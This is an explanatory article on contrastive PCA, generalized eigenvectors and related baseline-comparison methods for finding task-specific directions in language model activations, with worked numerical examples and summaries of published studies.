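# Comparing a task's activations with a baseline: contrastive PCA, generalized eigenvectors and the Fisher discriminant in language models

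## What do these methods compare, and where does plain PCA fall short?

Contrastive principal component analysis, generalized eigendecomposition and the Fisher discriminant are statistical methods for finding how one set of measurements differs from another. Language model researchers apply them to activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They collect one set of activations while the model works on a task or concept of interest, such as arithmetic or false statements, and a second set on reference text, called the baseline. They then look for the directions in which the two sets differ.

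These methods use a baseline because activations vary for many reasons at once. Arithmetic prompts differ in length, layout and tokens (words or pieces of words), and prompts unrelated to arithmetic differ in the same ways. Plain principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, uses no baseline. It ranks directions by how much the task's activations vary along them, but the directions with the most variation are often not specific to the task.

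### Activations, covariance and PCA

Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers that predict the next token of a text. The model keeps one vector for each token, and each component of each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives its state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

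where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector and $\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$ is the update from component $c$ of layer $\ell'$. A component is either an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens, or a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. An activation, from here on, means the vector at one layer and one token. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a common test bed, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

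Given $n$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the mean is their average and the covariance matrix describes their spread around it:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $C$ are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of the activations along any unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C v$.

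An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so that $Cv=\lambda v$, where the stretch factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, $\lambda$ equals the variance along $v$, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance. Plain PCA lists the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue down, so the first principal component is the direction of largest variance. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, illustrates covariance with two-dimensional points that have variances 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8. The leading eigenvector of that matrix lies mostly along the second axis, tilted a little towards the first, and its eigenvalue of about 3.73 is 85% of the total variance of 4.4.

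### Means, probes and steering

PCA needs no labels. When labels are available, the simplest method is the difference of means, $\mu_1-\mu_0$, which is the average activation of one class (true statements, for example) minus the average of the other. It takes very little compute and often works. But it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. When the examples are not balanced, this can include topic, writing style and length, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026).

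A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard logistic form,

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma\big(w^\top(h-\mu)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and training chooses the weights $w$. If a probe does well on examples it has not seen, the information is linearly decodable at that layer. The usual grade is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

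Steering starts with a chosen direction $v$ and tests how it affects the model's behaviour. While the model generates text, the experimenter adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations $h$, $h \leftarrow h + s\,v/\lVert v\rVert$, where $s$ sets the strength, and checks whether the output changes as intended.

One more quantity matters for comparing two sets. A covariance matrix has no record of where its set sits, because the formula subtracts the set's own mean. Suppose a task moves every activation by the same amount along some direction and changes nothing else. Its covariance is then identical to the baseline's, and a comparison of covariances alone finds nothing at all. The remedy is to measure the spread of both sets about one shared reference point $m$:

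$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i-m)(h_i-m)^\top = C+(\mu-m)(\mu-m)^\top.$$

A set's scatter about a common mean $m$ equals its covariance plus the outer product of its mean shift $\mu-m$ with itself (the matrix of all products of the shift's entries). Writing $h_i-m$ as $(h_i-\mu)+(\mu-m)$ and multiplying out gives these two terms, plus cross terms that average to zero because $h_i-\mu$ does. Along a single direction, a set with variance 4 whose mean lies 3 units from $m$ has a scatter of $4+3^2=13$. Xenos and colleagues build their steering method on the scatter matrix, with the average of all the class means as $m$, so a direction can count either because a class varies along it or because the class's mean differs from $m$ along it.

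### What takes up the variance

PCA ranks a direction $v$ by $v^\top C v$, the variance of the activations along it, regardless of what causes that variance. The residual stream carries a lot of other information, so a high-ranking direction may be unrelated to the task.

Position is the clearest case. In GPT-2 and similar models, the initial vector already encodes the token's position in the text, and attention heads later write position again, mostly in other directions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined five such heads and found that only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance of what each wrote about position lay in the subspace of the original code. There is therefore no single position subspace to delete. Token frequency is just as easy to recover. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle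 and Tan (2026) used linear regression on the activations of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to predict the current token's log frequency and log position, and explained about 93% of the variance of each on unseen articles.

Topic and wording also account for some of the variance in activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the residual stream into subspaces without using labels, and finds some that follow the current token, some that follow its position and some that follow the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) builds a "persona space" from activations recorded while models played hundreds of different characters. In three models, this space covered between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance on ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably came from content and syntax. A researcher who ran PCA on those responses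 to study persona would therefore be looking for a minority of the variance.

In the most extreme case, the largest source of variance has little to do with meaning. In many transformers, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first token of the text, which then serves as a default target for attention heads. These "massive activations" can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token cut that share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so in these two models the first component mostly separates the first token from the rest. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% even without the first token.

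The same paper tested how useful the component is for reading out content by training probes on eight models for four classification tasks (two on sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions). Average accuracy was 79% to 86% on full activations. Removing the first component changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points, while using only that component reduced it to 38–40%, compared with roughly 35% for guessing.

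The models need this component to predict text well. Fixing it at its overall average raised the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the component's average at each token position instead brought Llama's loss back to 2.60. The model uses the component mainly as a fixed marker of position, so it can be useless to someone looking for a concept even though the computation depends on it.

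### Decodable signals with little variance

This shows that large variance need not come from the task. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on the separate question of whether the task's own signal can be small and still be decodable.

The cleanest example is information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets one after another. The datasets differed only in the people they described, whose names were replaced with made-up aliases. They then asked the model about the aliases and trained probes to distinguish those from the first stage from those from the last. The probes were about 90% accurate on aliases not used to train them, but accuracy dropped to chance (50%) when the researchers shuffled the labels or fine-tuned on all six datasets mixed together.

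PCA shows almost none of this. In a companion run with two stages, the first component held under 7% of the variance and the first ten together held under 30%. Early and late aliases overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components. Similarly, in the six-stage run, the plane that best separates the six stage averages captured 1.13% of the activations' variance.

Two details make the result more telling. No giant component was in the way here, as the 7% shows. And every test question in a given run used the same template with aliases of equal length, so position and formatting could not vary. Even after that much control by design, the leading components were about something else. (The overlap is only documented for the first two components, so some of the signal may well sit in the next few.)

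Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine kinds of true and false statements. They compared the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along the most variable direction perpendicular to it. On average, the probe's direction held 7.5% of the variance and the perpendicular direction held 26.9%. For one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", which the probe separates well, the figures were 1.0% and 32.6%. For statements that require counting the cities in a list of five, they were 1.1% and 42.6%, and the probe's AUROC was 0.82.

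The gap does not appear for negated facts about cities or for conjunctions of two such facts, where the activations varied more along the truth direction than along any direction orthogonal to it. The small percentages tend to understate how far the activations move when a statement goes from false to true. They measure variance along a probe's weight vector, and training pushes the weights away from noisy directions because noise hurts classification.

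Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, make the broadest claim, that concepts sit in "spectrally quiet regions". They computed difference-of-means vectors for 27 word-level concepts (male and female, country and capital, verb forms) in 17 models, and measured how each vector's squared length spreads over a ranked list of eigenvectors. On average, the top eigenvectors had to include 93% of the variance before they covered half of a concept vector's squared length, against 76% for a random vector. This is the variance of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation into a score for each word of the vocabulary, so the result is indirect evidence about PCA on activations. The gap also disappears in the two Llama 3.2 models and reverses in OLMoE-1B-7B.

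Other studies test which directions affect the output. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top eight principal components, which held about 95% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 47 to 3,441. This result is less conclusive than it looks, because keeping any eight of the 768 dimensions would probably ruin the model's predictions.

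Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, ran a fairer test by including random directions as a control. At the final layer of GPT-2 small, the top principal components affected the output less than random directions did. Pushes of equal size moved the predicted distribution by 0.12 nats along the eight directions of largest variance, 0.56 along random directions, and 6.0 along the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive. GPT-2 is an unusually bad case for PCA, though. At the final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models, where variance is spread widely, Quemy found that PCA gave about as good a subspace as a method built around the output.

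Plain PCA can also succeed. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over whole solutions to mathematics problems. The first component for Llama3-8B separated symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. Choosing fine-tuning data along components like this one raised accuracy by up to 20% on one mathematics benchmark and 41% on another. Here the main variation across the examples was the variation of interest, and averaging over a whole solution smooths out much of what varies from token to token. However, the researchers could not tell from the order of the components which ones were useful, so they had to find out by pilot fine-tuning on examples from each end of the candidate directions.

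Plain PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, so it can still find the task's directions when the task accounts for most of the variation. But a single set of activations is not enough to determine whether it does.

### A three-direction example

A small made-up case makes the problem concrete, and it will serve to compare the other methods as well. Suppose activations vary along just three directions, uncorrelated with one another both on the task and on the baseline, with these variances:

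| Direction | Task variance | Baseline variance | Share of task variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared formatting | 100 | 98 | 90.9% |
| Task signal | 10 | 2 | 9.1% |
| Nearly silent direction | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05% |

Since the directions are uncorrelated, both covariance matrices are diagonal and the three directions are their eigenvectors. Plain PCA uses only the task column. Its top component is the first direction, formatting, with 91% of the variance, although formatting varies almost exactly as much on the baseline. The task signal is the second component, so keeping two components retains it, but nothing in the task column identifies it as the task signal.

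Three methods add the baseline information that plain PCA of the task activations leaves out. Contrastive PCA subtracts a multiple of the baseline covariance from the task covariance. Generalized eigendecomposition finds the directions with the largest ratio of task variance to baseline variance. The Fisher discriminant uses class labels to find directions where the difference between the class means is large relative to the variation within the classes.

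## How does contrastive PCA subtract the baseline?

Contrastive PCA searches for directions as plain PCA does, but it lowers each direction's score according to how much the baseline varies along it. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, introduced the method for problems such as comparing gene activity in cancer patients with gene activity in healthy people from a similar population. They look for the unit vector

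$$v^\star=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\; v^\top C_{\text{task}}\,v-\alpha\, v^\top C_{\text{base}}\,v \;=\; \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\; v^\top\big(C_{\text{task}}-\alpha C_{\text{base}}\big)v .$$

The first term is the task variance along $v$ and the second is the baseline variance. The analyst has to choose the contrast weight $\alpha\ge 0$, and most of the difficulty with the method comes from that choice.

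### Why the answer is an eigenvector

Write $A=C_{\text{task}}-\alpha C_{\text{base}}$. Both covariance matrices are symmetric, so $A$ is too, and it therefore has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$. Any unit vector is a combination $v=\sum_i a_iu_i$ with $\sum_i a_i^2=1$, and its score is

$$v^\top A v=\sum_i a_i^2\lambda_i .$$

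This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest, $\lambda_1$, and it equals $\lambda_1$ when $v=u_1$. The best direction is therefore the leading eigenvector of $A$.

The same reasoning covers a subspace of $k$ dimensions. Let the columns of $W$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, and add up their scores:

$$\operatorname{tr}(W^\top A W)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,p_i,\qquad p_i=\lVert W^\top u_i\rVert^2 .$$

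Each $p_i$ is the squared length of $u_i$ after projection onto the subspace, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the $p_i$ add up to $k$. The sum of the eigenvalues weighted by $p_i$ is therefore largest when $p_i=1$ for the $k$ largest eigenvalues and $p_i=0$ for the rest, which means keeping the top $k$ eigenvectors. The computation takes about as long as plain PCA.

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because a variance cannot be negative, but $A$ often has them. The eigenvalue of $u_i$ equals the task variance along $u_i$ minus $\alpha$ times the baseline variance, so it is negative when the task variance is less than $\alpha$ times the baseline variance. At $\alpha=1$, this means that the baseline varies more than the task along $u_i$. Analysts often read negative eigenvalues this way at any $\alpha$, but de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing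 between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, show that this reading fails when $\alpha$ is above 1. In the three-direction example, the formatting direction has an eigenvalue of $100-196=-96$ at $\alpha=2$, by far the lowest of the three, although formatting varies slightly more on the task than on the baseline.

### Digits on grass

Abid and colleagues made a set of images in which they knew what the method should find. They took 5,000 28-by-28-pixel patches of grass from photographs and superimposed a handwritten 0 or 1 on each. The grass accounts for most of the variance, so the zeros and ones are hard to tell apart on a plot of the first two principal components.

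They used patches of grass without digits, cut from different photographs, as the baseline. Contrastive PCA with $\alpha=2$ then produced two clusters, one for each digit, without using digit labels. The contrastive component had positive weights on the pixels where the ones lie and negative weights where the zeros lie, while the first component of plain PCA had most of its weight around the edges of the picture. Photographs of sky worked about as well as grass, so the baseline needs only a covariance similar to that of the unwanted variation.

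The evidence is a scatterplot of data to which the researchers had added the unwanted variation themselves. They also applied contrastive PCA to measured levels of 77 proteins in mice that had received shock therapy, using untreated mice as the baseline. It largely separated the mice with Down syndrome from the others. Plain PCA did not, and none of eight other methods they tried separated the mice as well as contrastive PCA did.

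### What the contrast weight trades off

In the three-direction example the eigenvectors are the same at every $\alpha$, and only their scores change:

| $\alpha$ | Shared formatting ($100-98\alpha$) | Task signal ($10-2\alpha$) | Nearly silent direction ($0.05-0.001\alpha$) | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | Formatting |
| 0.5 | 51 | 9 | 0.0495 | Formatting |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.049 | Task signal |
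| 2 | −96 | 6 | 0.048 | Task signal |
| 5 | −390 | 0 | 0.045 | Nearly silent |
| 10 | −880 | −10 | 0.04 | Nearly silent |

The task signal is the top component when $\alpha$ is between about 0.94 and 4.98. It ties with formatting at the lower value, where $100-98\alpha=10-2\alpha$ gives $\alpha=90/96$, and with the nearly silent direction at the upper value, $\alpha=9.95/1.999$.

Formatting has 90 more units of task variance than the task signal, but also 96 more units of baseline variance, which is 0.94 units gained for each unit added. The contrast weight $\alpha$ sets the minimum for this ratio, so once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.94, formatting scores lower than the task signal.

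Abid and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each direction can be plotted as a point, with its task variance on the horizontal axis and its baseline variance on the vertical axis. A direction is worth considering only if no other direction has at least as much task variance and no more baseline variance, with a strict improvement in one of them. These directions form the lower-right edge of the plot. As $\alpha$ varies, contrastive PCA's first direction traces out exactly this edge, and each value of $\alpha$ picks the point where a line of slope $1/\alpha$ touches it. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one point on the edge to another, and all three directions in the example lie on it.

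At $\alpha=0$ the method is plain PCA of the task activations. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes plain PCA restricted to the baseline's null space, the directions along which the baseline does not vary. This space can be large simply because there are fewer baseline activations than dimensions. After centring, 1,000 baseline activations vary along at most 999 dimensions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 have zero measured baseline variance, and no value of $\alpha$ penalises them. In an earlier preprint, *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), Abid and colleagues described this problem in a nonlinear version of the method. The transformed data had a large null space, so the baseline did little to cancel unwanted directions.

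### Why a single value can mislead

One reason is that the data may contain more than one real pattern. The 2017 preprint has a synthetic example with 400 points in four groups. The first ten features split the groups into two pairs, the next ten split them into two different pairs, and the last ten are strong noise that the baseline shares. The baseline varies moderately on the first ten features and little on the next ten. Plain PCA, where $\alpha = 0$, shows only noise. A small $\alpha$ shows the first pairing, a larger one separates all four groups, and an even larger one shows only the second pairing. An analyst who tried only one value could report either pairing as the structure of the data.

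The clearest clusters can also reflect the wrong variable. De Oliveira and colleagues compared photographs of happy and angry faces with neutral photographs of the same people, so only expression should have differed. At $\alpha=0.2$ the faces formed two clean clusters, which reflected skin colour. At $\alpha=1.7$ the first component separated the expressions, but the clusters were less distinct. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that someone without labels could easily have preferred the first result.

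Sampling error is another reason. A variance estimated from $n$ independent Gaussian samples has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ times the variance, so the largest variances have the largest errors. With 1,000 activations in each set, formatting's task variance of 100 and baseline variance of 98 each have an error of about 4.4. Their difference should be 2, but it has an error of about 6.3. The task signal scores only 8 at $\alpha=1$, so formatting would score higher by chance about one time in six. At $\alpha=2$ formatting scores −96, which is too low for sampling error to reverse the ranking.

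This is why values of $\alpha$ somewhat above 1 often work better than the plain difference. De Oliveira and colleagues simulated two 100-dimensional datasets in which the pattern to be found lay in two dimensions of low variance. Setting $\alpha=1$ found the pattern with 100,000 samples but failed with 1,000, where $\alpha=2$ succeeded. In another simulation the usable range was very narrow, and $\alpha=2.6$ gave the right answer while 2.2 and 3.0 did not. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) reports that putting more weight on the baseline often does better in practice, even though a simple model of signal plus noise implies that equal weights on the two covariances should be best.

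### Choosing a few values of α

Abid and colleagues do not try to find one correct value. Their procedure picks a few values that give clearly different results and leaves the choice to the analyst:

1. Run contrastive PCA for 40 values of $\alpha$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000, and keep the top $k$ eigenvectors each time (usually two).
2. Compare each pair of subspaces by their principal angles, which measure how far one subspace tilts away from the other. The similarity is the product of the cosines of these angles, so it is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 if some direction in one is perpendicular to the whole of the other.
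3. Group the subspaces by spectral clustering, a method that works from a table of pairwise similarities.
4. From each group take the medoid, the member most similar to the rest, and plot the task data in that subspace.

The analyst then looks at the plots and decides which is informative. This is reasonable for exploring data, since a person can judge three or four scatterplots in a minute. It is less useful as a step in an automatic pipeline, or when the pattern does not show up in a plot.

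In the three-direction example with $k=1$, the procedure selects formatting at 10 of the 40 values of $\alpha$, the task signal at 7 and the nearly silent direction at 23. These directions are perpendicular, so an analyst who asks for three groups gets one value of $\alpha$ for each. With $k=2$, the procedure selects formatting and the task signal when $\alpha$ is below about 1.02, and the task signal and the nearly silent direction when it is above. Both subspaces contain the task signal, so the choice of $\alpha$ matters much less here than with $k=1$.

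The number of components thus affects which values of $\alpha$ the procedure returns. De Oliveira and colleagues found this in recordings of rat neurons, where they compared rest after a maze task with rest before it. With $k=2$, one of the suggested values (1.43) revealed the layout of the track the rats had run. With $k=48$, the suggested values included 0.4 and 942.7, and neither revealed anything. This failure is weaker evidence against the procedure than it may seem, because $k=48$ keeps every dimension. Every $\alpha$ then gives the same subspace, so all the similarities equal 1 and the clustering cannot distinguish between values.

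Another way to choose $\alpha$ is to use labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, compared the activations of safety-trained language models with those of the corresponding base models on the same harmful and benign prompts. They tried eight values between 1 and 1,000 and kept $\alpha=100$, judging each value by how accurately a probe distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones in a held-out fifth of the data. This gives a definite value, but the method is no longer unsupervised, and the value is tied to that one distinction. It is also very high, since a direction scores above zero only if its variance in the trained model is more than 100 times its variance in the base model. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, and one of their models was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, so a penalty this heavy probably pushes the result towards the baseline's null space.

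### Several reference classes

A researcher who wants to steer a model towards one concept often has examples of many others. Contrastive Covariance Steering, by Xenos and colleagues, uses all of these examples as the baseline. For a target class $t$ with mean activation $\mu_t$, the method works as follows.

Average the class means to get a common centre $\mu_G$, so that each class counts equally whatever its size. For every class $c$, compute $S_c$, the scatter about this common mean, which includes the displacement $\mu_c-\mu_G$ as well as the covariance. Subtract $r$ times the average scatter of the other classes from the scatter of the target:

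$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N_t}S_c ,$$

where $\mathcal N_t$ is the set of other classes and $r$ has the role of $\alpha$. Take the top $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ as the columns of $W_t$. Finally, project the target's displacement onto the subspace they span:

$$v_t=W_tW_t^\top(\mu_t-\mu_G).$$

The resulting steering vector $v_t$ is a difference of means with some components removed, and the eigenvectors determine which components remain.

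Scatter matters here because another class can be a nuisance without varying much. If all the texts in another class are formal, that class's covariance adds almost nothing to the penalty for the formality direction, but its displacement adds a lot. The target's displacement enters $S_t$ in the same way, so a direction can rank highly even if the target is only shifted along it.

That favours confounds too. In the three-direction example, suppose the target's mean lies 4 units from the centre along formatting and 3 units along the task signal, while the many other classes have means close to the centre. The displacement is then mostly along formatting. With $r=1$, formatting scores $116-98=18$ and the task signal scores $19-2=17$, so a subspace with $k=1$ keeps the formatting and discards the signal. With $r=2$, the scores are −80 and 15, so the projection removes the 4 units of formatting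 and keeps the 3 units of signal, as intended.

With only two classes, the common centre lies halfway between the two means, so the displacements are equal and opposite and their outer products are identical. At $r=1$ the outer products cancel, so the displacements do not affect the subspace and $A_t$ is the difference of the two covariances. Above $r=1$ the method penalises the direction in which the class means differ. Having many other classes avoids this problem, provided their means do not also lie far from the centre along that direction.

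Xenos and colleagues selected $r$ for each concept by cross-validation on steering performance. The selected values ranged from 0, which means no subtraction, to 300. Both extremes occurred within one model, Qwen3-8B, with 0 for references to textures and 300 for specific numerical codes. Some of this spread may be noise in the selection.

Subtracting several classes at once goes back to *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2023), which Xenos and colleagues credit. Oldfield and colleagues wanted to separate what an image shows from how it looks in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space. To find a subspace for nouns, they gave nouns a weight of $1-\lambda$, subtracted adjectives, verbs and adverbs with a weight of $\lambda$ each, and kept the top $k$ eigenvectors. At $\lambda=0$ this is plain PCA of the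 nouns (for centred data), and at $\lambda=1$ it returns the directions in which the other three classes vary least. They used $\lambda=1/2$ throughout, which corresponds to $r=3$ for three other classes. They projected whole representations onto the subspace or its complement, whereas Contrastive Covariance Steering projects only the target's mean displacement.

### Dependence on scale

The main weakness of contrastive PCA, which plain PCA shares, is that the result depends on the scale of the coordinates. Multiplying a coordinate by 15 multiplies its variance in both sets, and its contribution to the difference, by 225. If the nearly silent direction in the example were a coordinate recorded on that scale, its variances would be 11.25 and 0.225. At $\alpha=1$ it would score about 11 and outrank the task signal, although the model had not changed. This matters in practice because transformers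 normalise the residual stream and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight before passing it to a layer. Activations collected before and after this step can therefore give different components.

The usual remedy for plain PCA is to standardise the data by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Abid and colleagues object in the 2017 preprint that this gives faint, noisy coordinates the same weight as important ones. Contrastive PCA often doesn't need standardising, because subtracting the baseline already cancels coordinates that are equally noisy in both sets. They tested this on 23 channels of readings from body-worn sensors, with a person lying still as the baseline. Without standardising, contrastive PCA separated two kinds of exercise, while a few very noisy channels dominated plain PCA. However, they extended the candidate values of $\alpha$ to 1,000,000 here, a thousand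 times their usual maximum.

At moderate $\alpha$, contrastive PCA does protect against faint noise, because the penalty is never negative and so no direction can score more than its task variance. The nearly silent direction can never score above 0.05, and it comes first only when $\alpha$ is large enough to push all the other scores below that. Standardising removes this limit. If each direction in the example had a task variance of 1, the baseline variances would be 0.98, 0.2 and 0.02, and the nearly silent direction would come first at every $\alpha$ above zero. It would also come first in a ranking by the ratio of task variance to baseline variance.

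## What changes when variances are divided instead of subtracted?

Generalized eigendecomposition ranks directions by this ratio. It looks for the vector $v$ that maximises

$$\rho(v)=\frac{v^\top C_{\text{task}}\,v}{v^\top C_{\text{base}}\,v},$$

the task variance along $v$ divided by the baseline variance. A ratio of 5 means that activations vary five times as much along $v$ on the task as on the baseline, and a ratio of 1 means that they vary equally. There is no contrast weight to choose. However, a ratio can be large merely because its denominator is tiny, and guarding against that brings in a different parameter.

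### From the ratio to an eigenvalue problem

Doubling the length of $v$ multiplies both variances by four and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the length can be fixed in any convenient way. The usual choice is $v^\top C_{\text{base}}v=1$. The task is then to maximise $v^\top C_{\text{task}}v$ under that condition, for which the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L(v,\rho)=v^\top C_{\text{task}}v-\rho\,(v^\top C_{\text{base}}v-1).$$

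Setting its gradient with respect to $v$ to zero gives

$$C_{\text{task}}\,v=\rho\,C_{\text{base}}\,v .$$

A vector that satisfies this equation is a generalized eigenvector, and $\rho$ is its generalized eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides on the left by $v^\top$ shows that $\rho$ equals the variance ratio along $v$, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest $\rho$.

If the baseline varies at least a little in every direction, three steps reduce this to an ordinary eigenvalue problem:

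1. Whiten the activations by multiplying each one by $C_{\text{base}}^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the baseline covariance. The baseline then has variance 1 in every direction.
2. Take the ordinary eigenvectors $r_i$ of the whitened task covariance, $C_{\text{base}}^{-1/2}C_{\text{task}}C_{\text{base}}^{-1/2}$. Their eigenvalues are the $\rho_i$.
3. Map each one back with $v_i=C_{\text{base}}^{-1/2}r_i$.

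The second step is plain PCA on the whitened task activations. Whitening shrinks directions in which the baseline varies a lot, so they rank highly only if the task activations vary even more along them.

The $r_i$ are perpendicular, but after mapping them back, the angle between $v_i$ and $v_j$ can be far from 90 degrees. The $v_i$ are instead orthogonal with respect to $C_{\text{base}}$, since $v_i^\top C_{\text{base}}v_j=r_i^\top r_j=0$ for $i\neq j$. The readings $v_i^\top h$ and $v_j^\top h$ are therefore uncorrelated on the baseline. They are also uncorrelated on the task, since $v_i^\top C_{\text{task}}v_j=\rho_j\,v_i^\top C_{\text{base}}v_j=0$.

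A two-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the baseline has correlated coordinates and the task adds 7 units of variance to the first coordinate only:

$$C_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_{\text{task}}=\begin{pmatrix}11&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Contrastive PCA with $\alpha=1$ returns the first coordinate axis, where the ratio is $11/4=2.75$. The leading generalized eigenvector is $(4,-3)$, with a ratio of 5. Projecting onto it subtracts part of the second coordinate from the first, which cancels some of the noise that the two share. The other eigenvector, $(0,1)$, has a ratio of 1 and is not perpendicular to $(4,-3)$. Subtracting variances therefore finds the direction in which the task added variance, while dividing them finds the weights that measure this added variance with the least relative noise.

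The sign of a generalized eigenvector is arbitrary, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same ratio of variances. Ordinary eigenvectors have the same ambiguity. Someone who wants to steer a model with a generalized eigenvector needs further information, such as a few labelled examples, to choose the sign.

The method is much older than its use on language models. Engineers of brain–computer interfaces know it as common spatial patterns. Each electrode on the scalp records a mixture of many sources, and the method finds a weighted sum of the electrode signals that varies strongly in one condition and weakly in another. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (Cohen, 2021) gives a practical introduction for brain recordings. The Fisher discriminant of 1936 is the special case in which the numerator is the outer product of a difference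 of class means.

Researchers trying to improve contrastive PCA have arrived at the same ratio several times. Chen, Wang and Giannakis (2018) call the method discriminative PCA in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Discriminative Analytics of Multiple Datasets*. *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction* (2019) calls it cPCA++, and Carilli, Jackson and Pachter (2025) call it ρPCA in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis I*. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026) extend ρPCA to spatial data and curves in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*.

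### Changing the coordinates

Suppose someone replaces every activation $h$ by $Mh$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. Both covariances change from $C$ to $MCM^\top$. For any vector $v$, let $v'=(M^\top)^{-1}v$. Then

$$v'^\top (MCM^\top)\,v'=v^\top C\,v$$

for the task and the baseline alike, so the ratio along $v'$ in the new coordinates equals the ratio along $v$ in the old ones. The reading is also the same, because $v'^\top Mh=v^\top h$. Every generalized eigenvalue therefore stays as it was, and each eigenvector still gives the same number for each activation.

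Contrastive PCA lacks this property. The difference $v^\top C_{\text{task}}v-\alpha v^\top C_{\text{base}}v$ also has the same value at $v'$, but contrastive PCA compares vectors of length 1, and $v'$ generally has a different length from $v$. Only rotations and reflections preserve all lengths. In the three-direction example, recording the nearly silent direction on a scale 15 times larger put it first in contrastive PCA at $\alpha=1$ but left its variance ratio at 50.

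This invariance is desirable in a neural network because, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, variance is not intrinsic to the network's behaviour. If we stretched a direction in the activations and rescaled the following layers to compensate, the network would compute exactly the same outputs, but a method that ranks directions by variance would give a different answer.

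Burns and colleagues made this remark about a plain PCA method for separating true answers from false ones without labels. As a remedy, they tried a search that minimises the variance within two clusters divided by the total variance. This ratio compares parts of one dataset with the whole, so it is related to generalized eigendecomposition but is not a case of it. Average accuracy over five models was 70.1% with the top principal component and 70.2% with the ratio. A sixth model, T0, went from 65.3% to 79.0%, but they left it out of the average because its training had included most of the test datasets. The argument from invariance is sound, but this experiment gives little evidence that the scale of the coordinates was limiting PCA's accuracy.

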